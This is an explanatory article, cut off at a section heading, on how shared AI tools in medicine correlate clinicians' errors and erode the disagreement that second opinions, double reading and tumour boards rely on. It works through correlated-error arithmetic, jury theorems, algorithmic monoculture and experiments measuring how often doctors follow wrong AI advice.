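# Shared AI systems, correlated errors and the loss of disagreement among clinicians

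## What disagreement between clinicians does, and how shared AI enters it

Clinicians' errors are correlated when doctors, nurses and pharmacists who judge the same patients tend to be wrong about the same ones. Much of medicine's protection against mistakes depends on a second person looking at a case. If two radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows cancer, one of them is wrong and their colleagues know to look again, but if both miss the cancer, there is no disagreement to prompt another look.

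Clinicians who check one another's work increasingly consult the same AI systems. Many are large language models (LLMs), which produce text and which clinicians use for diagnosis, treatment advice and summaries. A mistake in one model's advice can reach both the clinician making a decision and the colleague who is supposed to catch it. The same model can also correct a mistake that both would have made without it. Few studies have directly measured which happens more often.

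### Where medicine asks for a second judgement

The most familiar form is the second opinion. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* defines it as a re-evaluation of the first doctor's diagnosis or treatment by a second, independent doctor from the same field. Patients mostly ask for one when the first doctor has found no explanation or the treatment is not working, so disagreement rates among them are probably higher than in ordinary practice. In studies collected in the systematic review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. For lung cancer, the two opinions differed on the diagnosis in 9% of patients and on treatment in 37%. When the opinions differ, no third doctor steps in automatically. The patient has to weigh them and choose, as Benbassat describes in *Obtaining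 a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities* (2019), and doctors are less likely to tell old or poorly educated patients that they can ask for a second opinion.

In double reading, which is more formal, two clinicians judge the same case, and a third opinion or a discussion follows if they differ. *Breast screening*, the guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) programme in England, requires it for mammograms (breast X-rays). When the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman for assessment or return her to routine screening. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports the results from one Northern Irish unit over two years. Consensus meetings there discussed 815 women on whom the readers had differed, recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers.

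The English guidance also states that an arbitrator can improve specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, but not sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds. This is because the arbitrator rarely sees a scan unless at least one reader has already marked it.

A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists from several fields discuss a cancer patient's care, air their disagreements and agree on a joint recommendation. *The impact of a communal multidisciplinary tumour board on medical education* covers a board that reviewed 1,142 patients between 2013 and 2022. Its advice changed the attending unit's treatment plan in 264 of the 697 cases (38%) that units had brought with a question about treatment, and the diagnostic strategy in 110 of 354 (31%). Changes were rarer at a cancer centre where a second board also reviews treatment decisions. *The initiation of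 the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion* reports major changes in 8.9% of 30,183 decisions there and moderate ones in 6.4%. Unlike a dispute over whether a tumour is present, a dispute over treatment can have two reasonable answers, so a changed plan does not prove that the first was wrong.

In a specialist consultation, the treating doctor asks a colleague from another field for advice but still makes the decision. If the advice contradicts the working diagnosis, the treating doctor has to reconcile the two, often with another test or a further conversation. Pharmacists' checks are narrower. In an example from *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then checks the order, recalculates the dose and makes the same comparison.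 NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* adds that both people finish their checks, without knowing each other's results, before the process moves on. A mismatch should therefore hold up the drug until they find the cause. In a simulated sepsis case that ISMP cites, nurses checking alone caught 9% of dosing errors and 54% of wrong vials; with a double check they caught 33% and 100%.

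Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. If two clinicians took their answers from the same source, comparing those answers tests much less.

### Correlated, convergent and independent

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain caused by an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Blood thinners, which doctors give for some other causes of chest pain, could seriously harm him. Two clinicians assess him. If one diagnoses a heart attack and the other a clot in the lung, both are wrong, but their disagreement gives them a reason to investigate further. If both diagnose a heart attack, they start treating him for it.

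Errors are correlated when they occur on the same cases more often than they would if the judges erred independently. This is a pattern over many cases, so one patient cannot establish it, but both versions of the story would count towards it. Convergent error is correlated error in which the judges also give the same wrong answer, so nothing looks wrong. Only the second version of the story fits this definition. The two kinds of error differ only when a question has more than one possible wrong answer. When the question is whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, two readers who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

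Suppose the first clinician types the symptoms into a chatbot. It returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, with heart attack at the top and no mention of dissection. The clinician has noticed that the man's blood pressure differs between his arms, which points to a dissection, but stops considering it. This is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what it leaves out. The "following rate" is how often a clinician adopts the AI's answer when it differs from what they would have concluded alone.

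If the second clinician asks the same chatbot, the chatbot becomes a shared model. A shared model is an AI system, or a component such as its base model or evidence source, that informs several judgements meant to check one another. The second clinician's judgement is independent if they form it without seeing the colleague's answer or a source of advice that both share. An unaided read takes place before or without any AI output, but it is not necessarily independent, because the reader may have seen the colleague's note.

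Dissent is a clinician's recorded or spoken disagreement with a colleague's or an AI system's conclusion. In the example, the second clinician would dissent by noting in the record that the unequal blood pressures do not fit a heart attack. Doubt that a clinician keeps private prompts no response from others, and clinicians have reasons to keep it private. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists who, when giving second opinions, avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. ISMP lists deference to authority as a common cause of failed medication checks, including cases where one person senses an error and the other easily talks them out of it.

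### Errors that clinicians shared before AI

Clinicians' errors are partly correlated even without shared AI. Two radiologists may have trained in the same hospital and follow the same guidelines, and both will find the same faint tumours hard to see. ISMP distinguishes endogenous errors, which are random slips within one person such as miscalculating a dose, from exogenous errors, which arise from outside conditions such as a badly designed drug label. A second person checking independently rarely repeats the first person's slip but is often misled by the same label. Wrong advice from a shared model is more like the bad label than the random slip.

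In practice, clinicians' checks are not fully independent either. English screening services can choose blind reading, which hides the first reader's result from the second, but according to the guidance, paperwork may still reveal it. In a 2016 study cited by ISMP, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

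A clinic therefore has to ask whether AI increases or reduces the errors its clinicians share. AI can reduce them by pointing out a faint tumour that both readers would have missed, but it can also add to them by steering both readers away from a tumour that one of them would have caught. The more errors two readers share, the less useful the second reader is.

### How one model reaches several judges

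Shared AI enters most directly when both clinicians ask the same chatbot. *Have a thorny medical question?* (Lohr, 2026), a New York Times article, describes a night shift at Mount Sinai hospital in New York when a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms. Within seconds, two medical students and a resident were consulting OpenEvidence, a free chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical journals. About a third of Mount Sinai's 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. Other institutions have introduced the tool themselves. NewYork-Presbyterian announced a deployment across the care teams of its hospital system and two medical schools, and presented equal access for every clinician as the benefit. Equal access may well be a benefit, but it also gives the person who decides and the person who checks the same source of advice. They may still get different answers, since an LLM's output varies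 with the wording of the question and can vary even when the wording is the same.

A second route is the patient's electronic record, where clinicians see the AI's output without asking for it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives the example of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, a model inside the record that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse, a ward doctor and a visiting specialist can all see such a warning before they have formed a view.

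AI-written notes are harder to recognise as advice. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that, in an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 28% used AI to generate chart summaries and 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The next clinician to read such a document may never have used a chatbot. But if the summary omits the unequal blood pressures, the case will look like a heart attack, and a second opinion based on that summary will lack the same information. Some products now combine note-writing with advice. Abridge, whose software writes up patient visits, is adding decision support, according to Lohr.

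The last route is the hardest for a hospital to see. Products with different names can run on the same base model (the general-purpose model that a developer adapts for a particular use) or draw on the same body of evidence. A clinic that buys its note-writer from one company and its diagnostic aid from another may think it has two sources when it has one. Even products built on different base models can err on the same cases.

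### How many clinicians use the same system

The largest claims about use come from OpenEvidence itself. In a January 2026 fundraising announcement, the company said that more than 40% of US physicians used its system daily and counted about 18 million consultations in December 2025. By June, Lohr was reporting that more than half of US physicians used it regularly, a term that can mean many things, and that they had asked it 30 million questions in May, by the company's count.

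A study in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026 gives a firmer count, although three of its authors work for OpenEvidence (Nonalgorithmic, *When the answer will be there*, 2026). The study covers 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. That total includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so it does not directly give the share of doctors who are users.

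O'Reilly reports that 81% of the doctors in the AMA survey used AI of any kind professionally, but only 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. Of the questions clinicians put to OpenEvidence, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Shared advice therefore concerns treatment and management more often than diagnosis. Most published evaluations, however, test diagnosis and exam questions, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language medical blog.

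Clinicians also often ask about matters outside their own specialty. These made up 88% of questions in emergency medicine and 35% in the specialty with the lowest share, according to Nonalgorithmic's account of the JAMA study. Clinicians are least able to spot a wrong answer to these questions, and the model's answer may replace the judgment of a specialist they would otherwise have called. A doctor at a small hospital in Fairbanks, Alaska, told Lohr that the app was like having "a bunch of specialists in your pocket". Her hospital can pay for consultations with a large medical centre, but she increasingly relies on OpenEvidence instead, which saves time and money.

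These figures don't measure how often two clinicians consult the same system about the same patient. If half of all doctors used a system and users were spread at random, both doctors would be users in a quarter of all pairs. Hospital-wide deployments will raise that share in some places, but two doctors who use the same system may not both consult it about a given patient.

### A clinic with two readers and a tie-breaker

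In a hypothetical clinic, two clinicians each mark every scan as normal or suspicious. If both mark it normal, the patient goes home, and if both mark it suspicious, the patient comes back for tests. A third clinician sees and decides only the scans they disagree on.

Norway's breast screening programme works almost this way, but the two radiologists first discuss any scan that either has marked and call in a third only if they cannot agree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) analysed the programme's results for 487,118 women. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of them (23%) one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as negative. A programme could miss cancers like these if its second reader starts to miss the same ones as the first. The two radiologists disagreed on about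 35,800 examinations, and only roughly one in fifty of those led to a cancer diagnosis at that screening.

Another 911 women had interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening and before the next one. In 735 of these cases, both radiologists had scored the scan as negative. Many of those tumours would not have been visible at the time, so not all 735 were shared errors. Earlier reviews that Martiniussen and colleagues cite found that 20% to 25% of interval cancers were visible on the previous mammograms. In a further 117 cases, at least one radiologist had marked the scan and the discussion then dismissed it, so discussing a disagreement can still lead to the wrong decision.

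If both readers in the clinic use the same AI tool, the patient benefits when it marks a tumour that both would have missed. When the tool misses a tumour that just one reader would have marked without it, the scan goes to the third clinician only if that reader holds to their own view. If the reader follows the tool instead, the clinic records two normal readings, as it would for a healthy patient.

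## Calculating what a second opinion is worth when errors are correlated

The value of a second reader depends on how often each reader is wrong and how strongly their errors are correlated. The calculation is short for a yes/no diagnosis.

Let e be the chance that a reader is wrong, and assume it is the same for both readers. If they err independently, the chance that both are wrong is e × e, or e². The correlation, r, measures how far the real figure lies above that. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the readers are always wrong on the same cases. More exactly, r is the excess of joint error over e², divided by e(1−e), which is the largest excess possible. Rearranging gives:

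**chance that both are wrong = e² + r·e(1−e)**

The readers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Each reader is wrong alone with a probability of e minus the joint error, so the chance of disagreement is twice that, or 2 × [e − e² − r·e(1−e)]. This simplifies to:

**chance that they disagree = 2e(1−e)(1−r)**

If two readers are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent (r = 0), both are wrong on 0.2² = 4% of cases and they disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If r = 0.5, each reader is still wrong on 20% of cases, but both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% and they disagree on only 16%. Agreement is then weaker evidence that the answer is right. With independent errors, the readers agree on 68% of cases and are wrong on about 6% of those (4/68). With r = 0.5, they agree on 84% and are wrong on about 14% of those (12/84).

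A clinic can count disagreements without knowing the correct diagnoses, but it needs them to count joint errors. The disagreement rate alone doesn't show whether joint errors have become more or less common. If disagreement falls from 32% to 16%, r may have risen to 0.5, which would triple the joint error rate. But the readers may instead have improved while still erring independently, so that each is wrong on only about 9% of cases and both are wrong on less than 1%.

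In screening, readers miss cancers at one rate and wrongly recall healthy women at another, so the formulas apply separately to each group.

### Three readers and one model

In the hypothetical clinic, two clinicians read every scan and a third decides the ones they disagree on. Suppose each of the three is right on 80% of scans when working alone, with errors independent of the others'. An AI model is right on 90% of scans, and its mistakes are no more likely on the scans that the readers find hard. The table compares the clinic without the model to two versions that use it. In the first, each reader, including the third, has a following rate of one half and decides independently of the others whether to follow. In the second, all three always copy the model.

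| | Unaided | Each follows the model half the time | All copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader's accuracy when the model is right (90% of scans) | 80% | 80% + ½ × 20% = 90% | 100% |
| One reader's accuracy when the model is wrong (10% of scans) | 80% | ½ × 80% = 40% | 0% |
| One reader's accuracy overall | 80% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% | 90% |
| First two readers both wrong | 0.2² = 4.0% | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 4.5% | 10.0% |
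| First two readers disagree | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32.0% | 0.9 × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) + 0.1 × (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 21.0% | 0% |
| They disagree and the third reader is wrong | 0.32 × 0.2 = 6.4% | 0.9 × 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.48 × 0.6 = 4.5% | 0% |
| All wrong outcomes | 4.0% + 6.4% = 10.4% | 4.5% + 4.5% = 9.0% | 10.0% |
| **Group accuracy** | **89.6%** | **91.0%** | **90.0%** |
| **Wrong outcomes preceded by a disagreement** | 6.4 ÷ 10.4 = **62%** | 4.5 ÷ 9.0 = **50%** | **0%** |

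Group accuracy in this example stays between 89.6% and 91.1% whatever following rate the readers share, but the disagreements that warn of possible errors disappear. Of every 1,000 scans, the unaided clinic gets 104 wrong, and it has a recorded disagreement between the first two readers on 64 of those. When all three readers copy the model, the clinic gets 100 wrong and has no recorded disagreement on any of them. A clinic that audited only its final accuracy would see almost no difference between readers who ignore the model and readers who copy it.

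The mix of patients the clinic gets wrong also shifts a lot, even though the average stays steady. With a following rate of one half, the group's accuracy rises from 89.6% to 97.2% on scans that the model gets right, but falls from 89.6% to 35.2% on scans that the model gets wrong.

Suppose the first two readers follow the model half the time and the third works without it. The third reader would then be right on 80% of all scans instead of 85%, but group accuracy rises slightly, from 91.0% to 91.3%. This happens because the third reader sees only the scans on which the first two disagree, and the model is wrong on 23% of those, compared with 10% of all scans.

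### The dependence penalty

The dependence penalty is the accuracy a group would have if its members erred independently, minus the accuracy it has. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer*, define it this way for committees of three that decide by majority. If each member is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

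**p³ + 3p²(1−p)**

In the middle column of the table, p is 0.85, so the group's accuracy would be 0.614 + 0.325 = 93.9% if errors were independent. Its real accuracy is 91.0%, so the dependence penalty is 2.9 points. When all three copy the model, p is 0.9 and the group's accuracy is 90.0%. Independent errors would give 97.2%, so the penalty is 7.2 points.

The penalty shows how much of the readers' individual improvement fails to reach the group, not the harm done by introducing AI. In the middle column, each reader became five points more accurate, which would have made the group 4.3 points more accurate if their errors had stayed independent. The penalty of 2.9 points reduces that gain to 1.4 points, but the group is still more accurate than the unaided group, which has no penalty. A penalty can also arise without AI. He and colleagues found one in committees of trainees who had no AI,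 and a smaller one in committees whose members had AI while diagnosing.

### Larger groups and Condorcet's theorem

The mathematics of majority decisions goes back to the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that likelihood approaches 100%. If each reader is 80% accurate, for example, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five and 96.7% in a group of seven.

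The independence assumption rarely holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even people who never speak to each other share evidence, and evidence that misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest. The entry describes a revised theorem that allows for this. Larger groups still do better, provided that shared circumstances help the members at least as often as they mislead them by the same amount. But their accuracy levels off below 100%, roughly at the probability that the shared evidence supports the right answer.

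*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced a standard model of dependence in which each member of a group copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. The table above uses a version of this model in which the opinion leader is an AI system.

If more readers are added to the case in the middle column, where each follows the model half the time, five readers reach 92.4% and seven reach 92.7%. After that, accuracy falls with every pair of readers added, and in a very large group it approaches 90%, the accuracy of the model. The majority vote of a large group is almost always right when the model is right, because each reader then has a 90% chance of being right, but almost always wrong when the model is wrong, because that chance drops to 40%.

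In this example, a shared model therefore helps a group of three but harms a group of five or more. Seven unaided readers, each 80% accurate, reach 96.7% accuracy as a group, while seven readers who partly follow the model, each 85% accurate, reach 92.7%. *Are good leaders truly good* describes a related paradox, in which a reliable opinion leader can be bad for a group's decisions and an unreliable one can be good for them.

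Tumour boards discuss cases rather than simply counting votes, so these figures do not apply to them directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, discussion gives members more sources in common, which makes their judgements less independent, but it also usually makes each member more accurate. Accuracy improves because members bring different information, and specialists who have all read the same AI summary have less to tell one another.

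### When there are many possible wrong answers

For an open-ended diagnosis, such as the one in the chest-pain case, two clinicians can both be wrong and still disagree, so the calculation needs one more number. Let c be the chance that two wrong answers are the same, given that both clinicians are wrong. Then:

**chance of the same wrong answer = c × [e² + r·e(1−e)]**

If clinicians choose their wrong answers independently, and five wrong answers are equally likely, c is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one wrong answer accounts for 60% of the mistakes and four others for 10% each, c is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4. Some diagnoses are easily mistaken for others, so c can be fairly high even without AI.

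With e = 0.2 and r = 0.5, both clinicians are wrong on 12% of cases. If c is 0.2, they share a wrong answer on 2.4% of cases and visibly disagree on the other 9.6%. If they take their wrong answers from the same source and c rises to 0.9, they share a wrong answer on 10.8% of cases. Convergent error has more than quadrupled, but counting only how often both clinicians are wrong would miss this change because that rate is still 12%.

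The same thing happens in the clinic with a following rate of one half. Suppose the readers are now naming a diagnosis, and two wrong answers have a one in five chance of matching unless both came from the model. Unaided, the first two readers share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 4% = 0.8% of cases. With the model, both adopt its wrong answer on 10% × ½ × ½ = 2.5% of cases. Another 2.0% of cases have two wrong answers that did not both come from the model, and one fifth of those match, which adds 0.4%. Joint error therefore rises only from 4.0% to 4.5%, but convergent error more than triples, from 0.8% to 2.9%.

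Having many possible wrong answers normally helps protect a group from choosing one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, List and Goodin showed in 2001 that if members judge independently, the most popular answer in a large enough group will be correct even if fewer than half choose it. Each member only has to be more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. Shared advice can break that condition. When the model in the example is wrong, 40% of readers give the right answer and at least 50% give the model's wrong answer. Without the model, the readers who erred would have split among several diagnoses, and the right one would have won easily.

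### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

If all three readers in the clinic copied a model that was right 85% of the time, each reader's accuracy would rise by five percentage points, but the group's would fall from 89.6% to 85%. Any model more accurate than one reader but less accurate than three independent readers together would have the same effect. A clinician who looked only at their own results would have good reason to use such a model.

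Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a more surprising result of this kind that doesn't involve voting. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

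If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, so an error that pushed a strong candidate down the list affects both hires. A fresh human ranking would give that candidate another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which may do better by meeting again to draw up a new ranking than by hiring the runner-up from its first one.

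Their theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either is on average better than the second choice in the same ranking. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm that hires first chooses less accurately. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to use regardless of what the other does, even though the two hires would be better overall if both firms used humans. The result does not depend on a sudden change in the job market or a malfunction.

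The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small, and it does not always occur. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the two hires was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave, though it leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

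The theorem fits some decisions in medicine better than others. Two residency programmes choosing from the same applicants resemble the two firms quite closely, since an applicant can join only one of them. Two funders choosing research proposals are similar if neither will pay for a project that the other has taken. The theorem fits diagnosis poorly because two clinicians can both give the same correct diagnosis, so the voting arithmetic is a better guide to second opinions. The incentive is still the same, though, in that each person can gain by consulting the better source while the group loses.

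### Errors that coincide without copying

In the table, readers' errors were independent until the model was introduced. Real readers' errors are correlated even without a model, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. They would run the versions side by side and treat the majority output as correct. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on large numbers of inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever they agreed, much as a clinic accepts a normal result when two readers agree on it.

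In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests.

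Programmers who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programmers at different universities also had failures in common, so similar teaching on one campus does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that the mistakes left after testing may be the ones people tend to share.

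The experiment covered one small program written by students. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). The method has attracted new interest now that LLMs have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

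AI models can share failures in the same way. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses how often several models trained on one dataset are all wrong about the same case. Some errors come from random choices during training, and retraining can remove them. Others come from gaps in the data. If one patient in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, a random dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no one from that group. Every model trained on that dataset may then fail on such patients, and only more data will help. With 5,000 patients, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%.

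*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied the engineers' reasoning to computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader. A cancer goes undetected if both the software and the reader miss it. Even if the reader searches without seeing the software's marks, the chance of this is the product of the two miss rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when the software tends to miss the same cancers as the reader. This term corresponds to r·e(1−e) in the formula for two readers.

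Readers' errors can be correlated simply because some scans are harder than others. Suppose that 80% of scans are easy and that each reader is wrong on 10% of easy scans and 60% of difficult ones. Each reader is then wrong on 20% of scans overall. Two readers working separately are both wrong on 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 8% of scans, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent, so r is 0.25. A majority vote of three unaided readers is correct on 84.8% of scans instead of 89.6%. The dependence penalty is therefore 4.8 points even without AI.

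Two shared models with the same average accuracy can therefore give a clinic quite different protection against errors, depending on which scans they get wrong. Suppose, as before, that the model is 90% accurate and each reader follows it half the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over easy and difficult scans, group accuracy rises to 89.2%, and the share of scans that the first two readers both get wrong falls from 8% to 5.5%. The share of wrong outcomes preceded by a disagreement stays at about half. If all of the model's mistakes fall on difficult scans, group accuracy still reaches 88.3%, but the share that the first two readers both get wrong falls only to 7.5%, and the share of wrong outcomes preceded by a disagreement drops from 47% to 36%.

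Strigini and colleagues made a similar point with invented but realistic figures. In their example, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. The reader misses 14% of the easy cancers when the software marks them correctly and 18% when it does not. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40% and 90%. Overall, the reader and the software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers reduces this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1%.

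They call the gap between the reader's two miss rates a "coherence index". It is 4 points for the easy cancers and 50 for the difficult ones. A wide gap does not prove that the reader is following the software, because a group of cases may include some that are easy for both and others that are hard for both. To separate the software's influence from shared difficulty, researchers need to know how the same readers judge the same cases without it.

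Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, had such data. They reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, both with and without computer-aided detection. The original study had found no significant average effect, but the reanalysis suggested that the software helped some readers and hindered others. With the software, the 44 readers who were less good at telling scans with cancer from healthy ones found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

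The software also tended to make errors on the same cancers as the readers, so it helped them least with the cancers they were most likely to get wrong. The analysis was exploratory and included only six readers.

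## Estimating how often clinicians follow wrong advice

The readers in the hypothetical clinic followed the model half the time, but that figure was an assumption. To replace it with an estimate, a clinic needs to know how often its staff follow wrong advice. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately supplied wrong advice.

### Doctors trained to use ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the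 six cases. The errors were "subtle yet clinically significant", according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the diagnosis each doctor named as most likely, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

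The two results overlap because the top diagnosis earns up to 18 points in the reasoning score, while most other items earn at most one. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the plan the team registered in April 2025, gave the top diagnosis at most two points. The heavier weighting makes the reasoning score depend more on the final answer, so the result for the top diagnosis is easier to interpret.

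Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. It also included no untrained doctors. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect in these doctors, but does not show how much training helps.

### Turning accuracy into a following rate

The 14.4-point gap in the accuracy of the two groups' top diagnoses is an average over all six cases, and everyone received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three must have been about 29 points.

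That larger gap is an estimate of the following rate. Let u be the chance that a clinician is right unaided, and f the following rate. When the advice is right, the clinician is right with probability u + f(1−u). When it is wrong, the probability is u(1−f). Subtracting one from the other removes u:

**accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = f**

In the hypothetical clinic, for example, a reader was 90% accurate when the model was right and 40% accurate when it was wrong, and subtracting the second figure from the first gives a following rate of 0.5. For Qazi and colleagues' doctors, the same subtraction gives about 0.3, or nearly 0.4 using the adjusted difference. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and among those who did, the rate would have been between 0.4 and 0.5. These figures are rough, partly because the scoring gave half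 marks for a reasonable second-best diagnosis.

The subtraction assumes that clinicians follow right and wrong advice equally often. If they don't, it gives a weighted average of the two rates. A study that also includes unaided reads of the same cases can isolate the rate for wrong advice:

**f = 1 − (accuracy with wrong advice ÷ unaided accuracy)**

This version counts only cases where a clinician gives up a right answer. It leaves out cases where a clinician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis. That switch doesn't lower accuracy, but it can turn a visible disagreement into a convergent error.

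### Radiologists and false alarms

An older experiment found much higher rates. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

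Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the experiment included no readings without AI, so we can only estimate how often each group followed the AI by subtracting the second figure from the first. This gives rates of 0.60, 0.57 and 0.37, if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest.

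*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did include unaided reads, and it used real mistakes made by a commercial product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a looping blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

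Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 ratings of these spots. With it, they were certain in 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 certain ratings to 14, a change that could easily be chance. The three most experienced readers gave 19 certain ratings both times. Moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" is not the same as accepting the software's finding, so these numbers overstate how often the readers followed it.

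The false alarms misled the inexperienced readers, but these readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. A department that withheld the tool from its juniors to protect them from false alarms would lose that gain.

### Wrong predictions from a trained model

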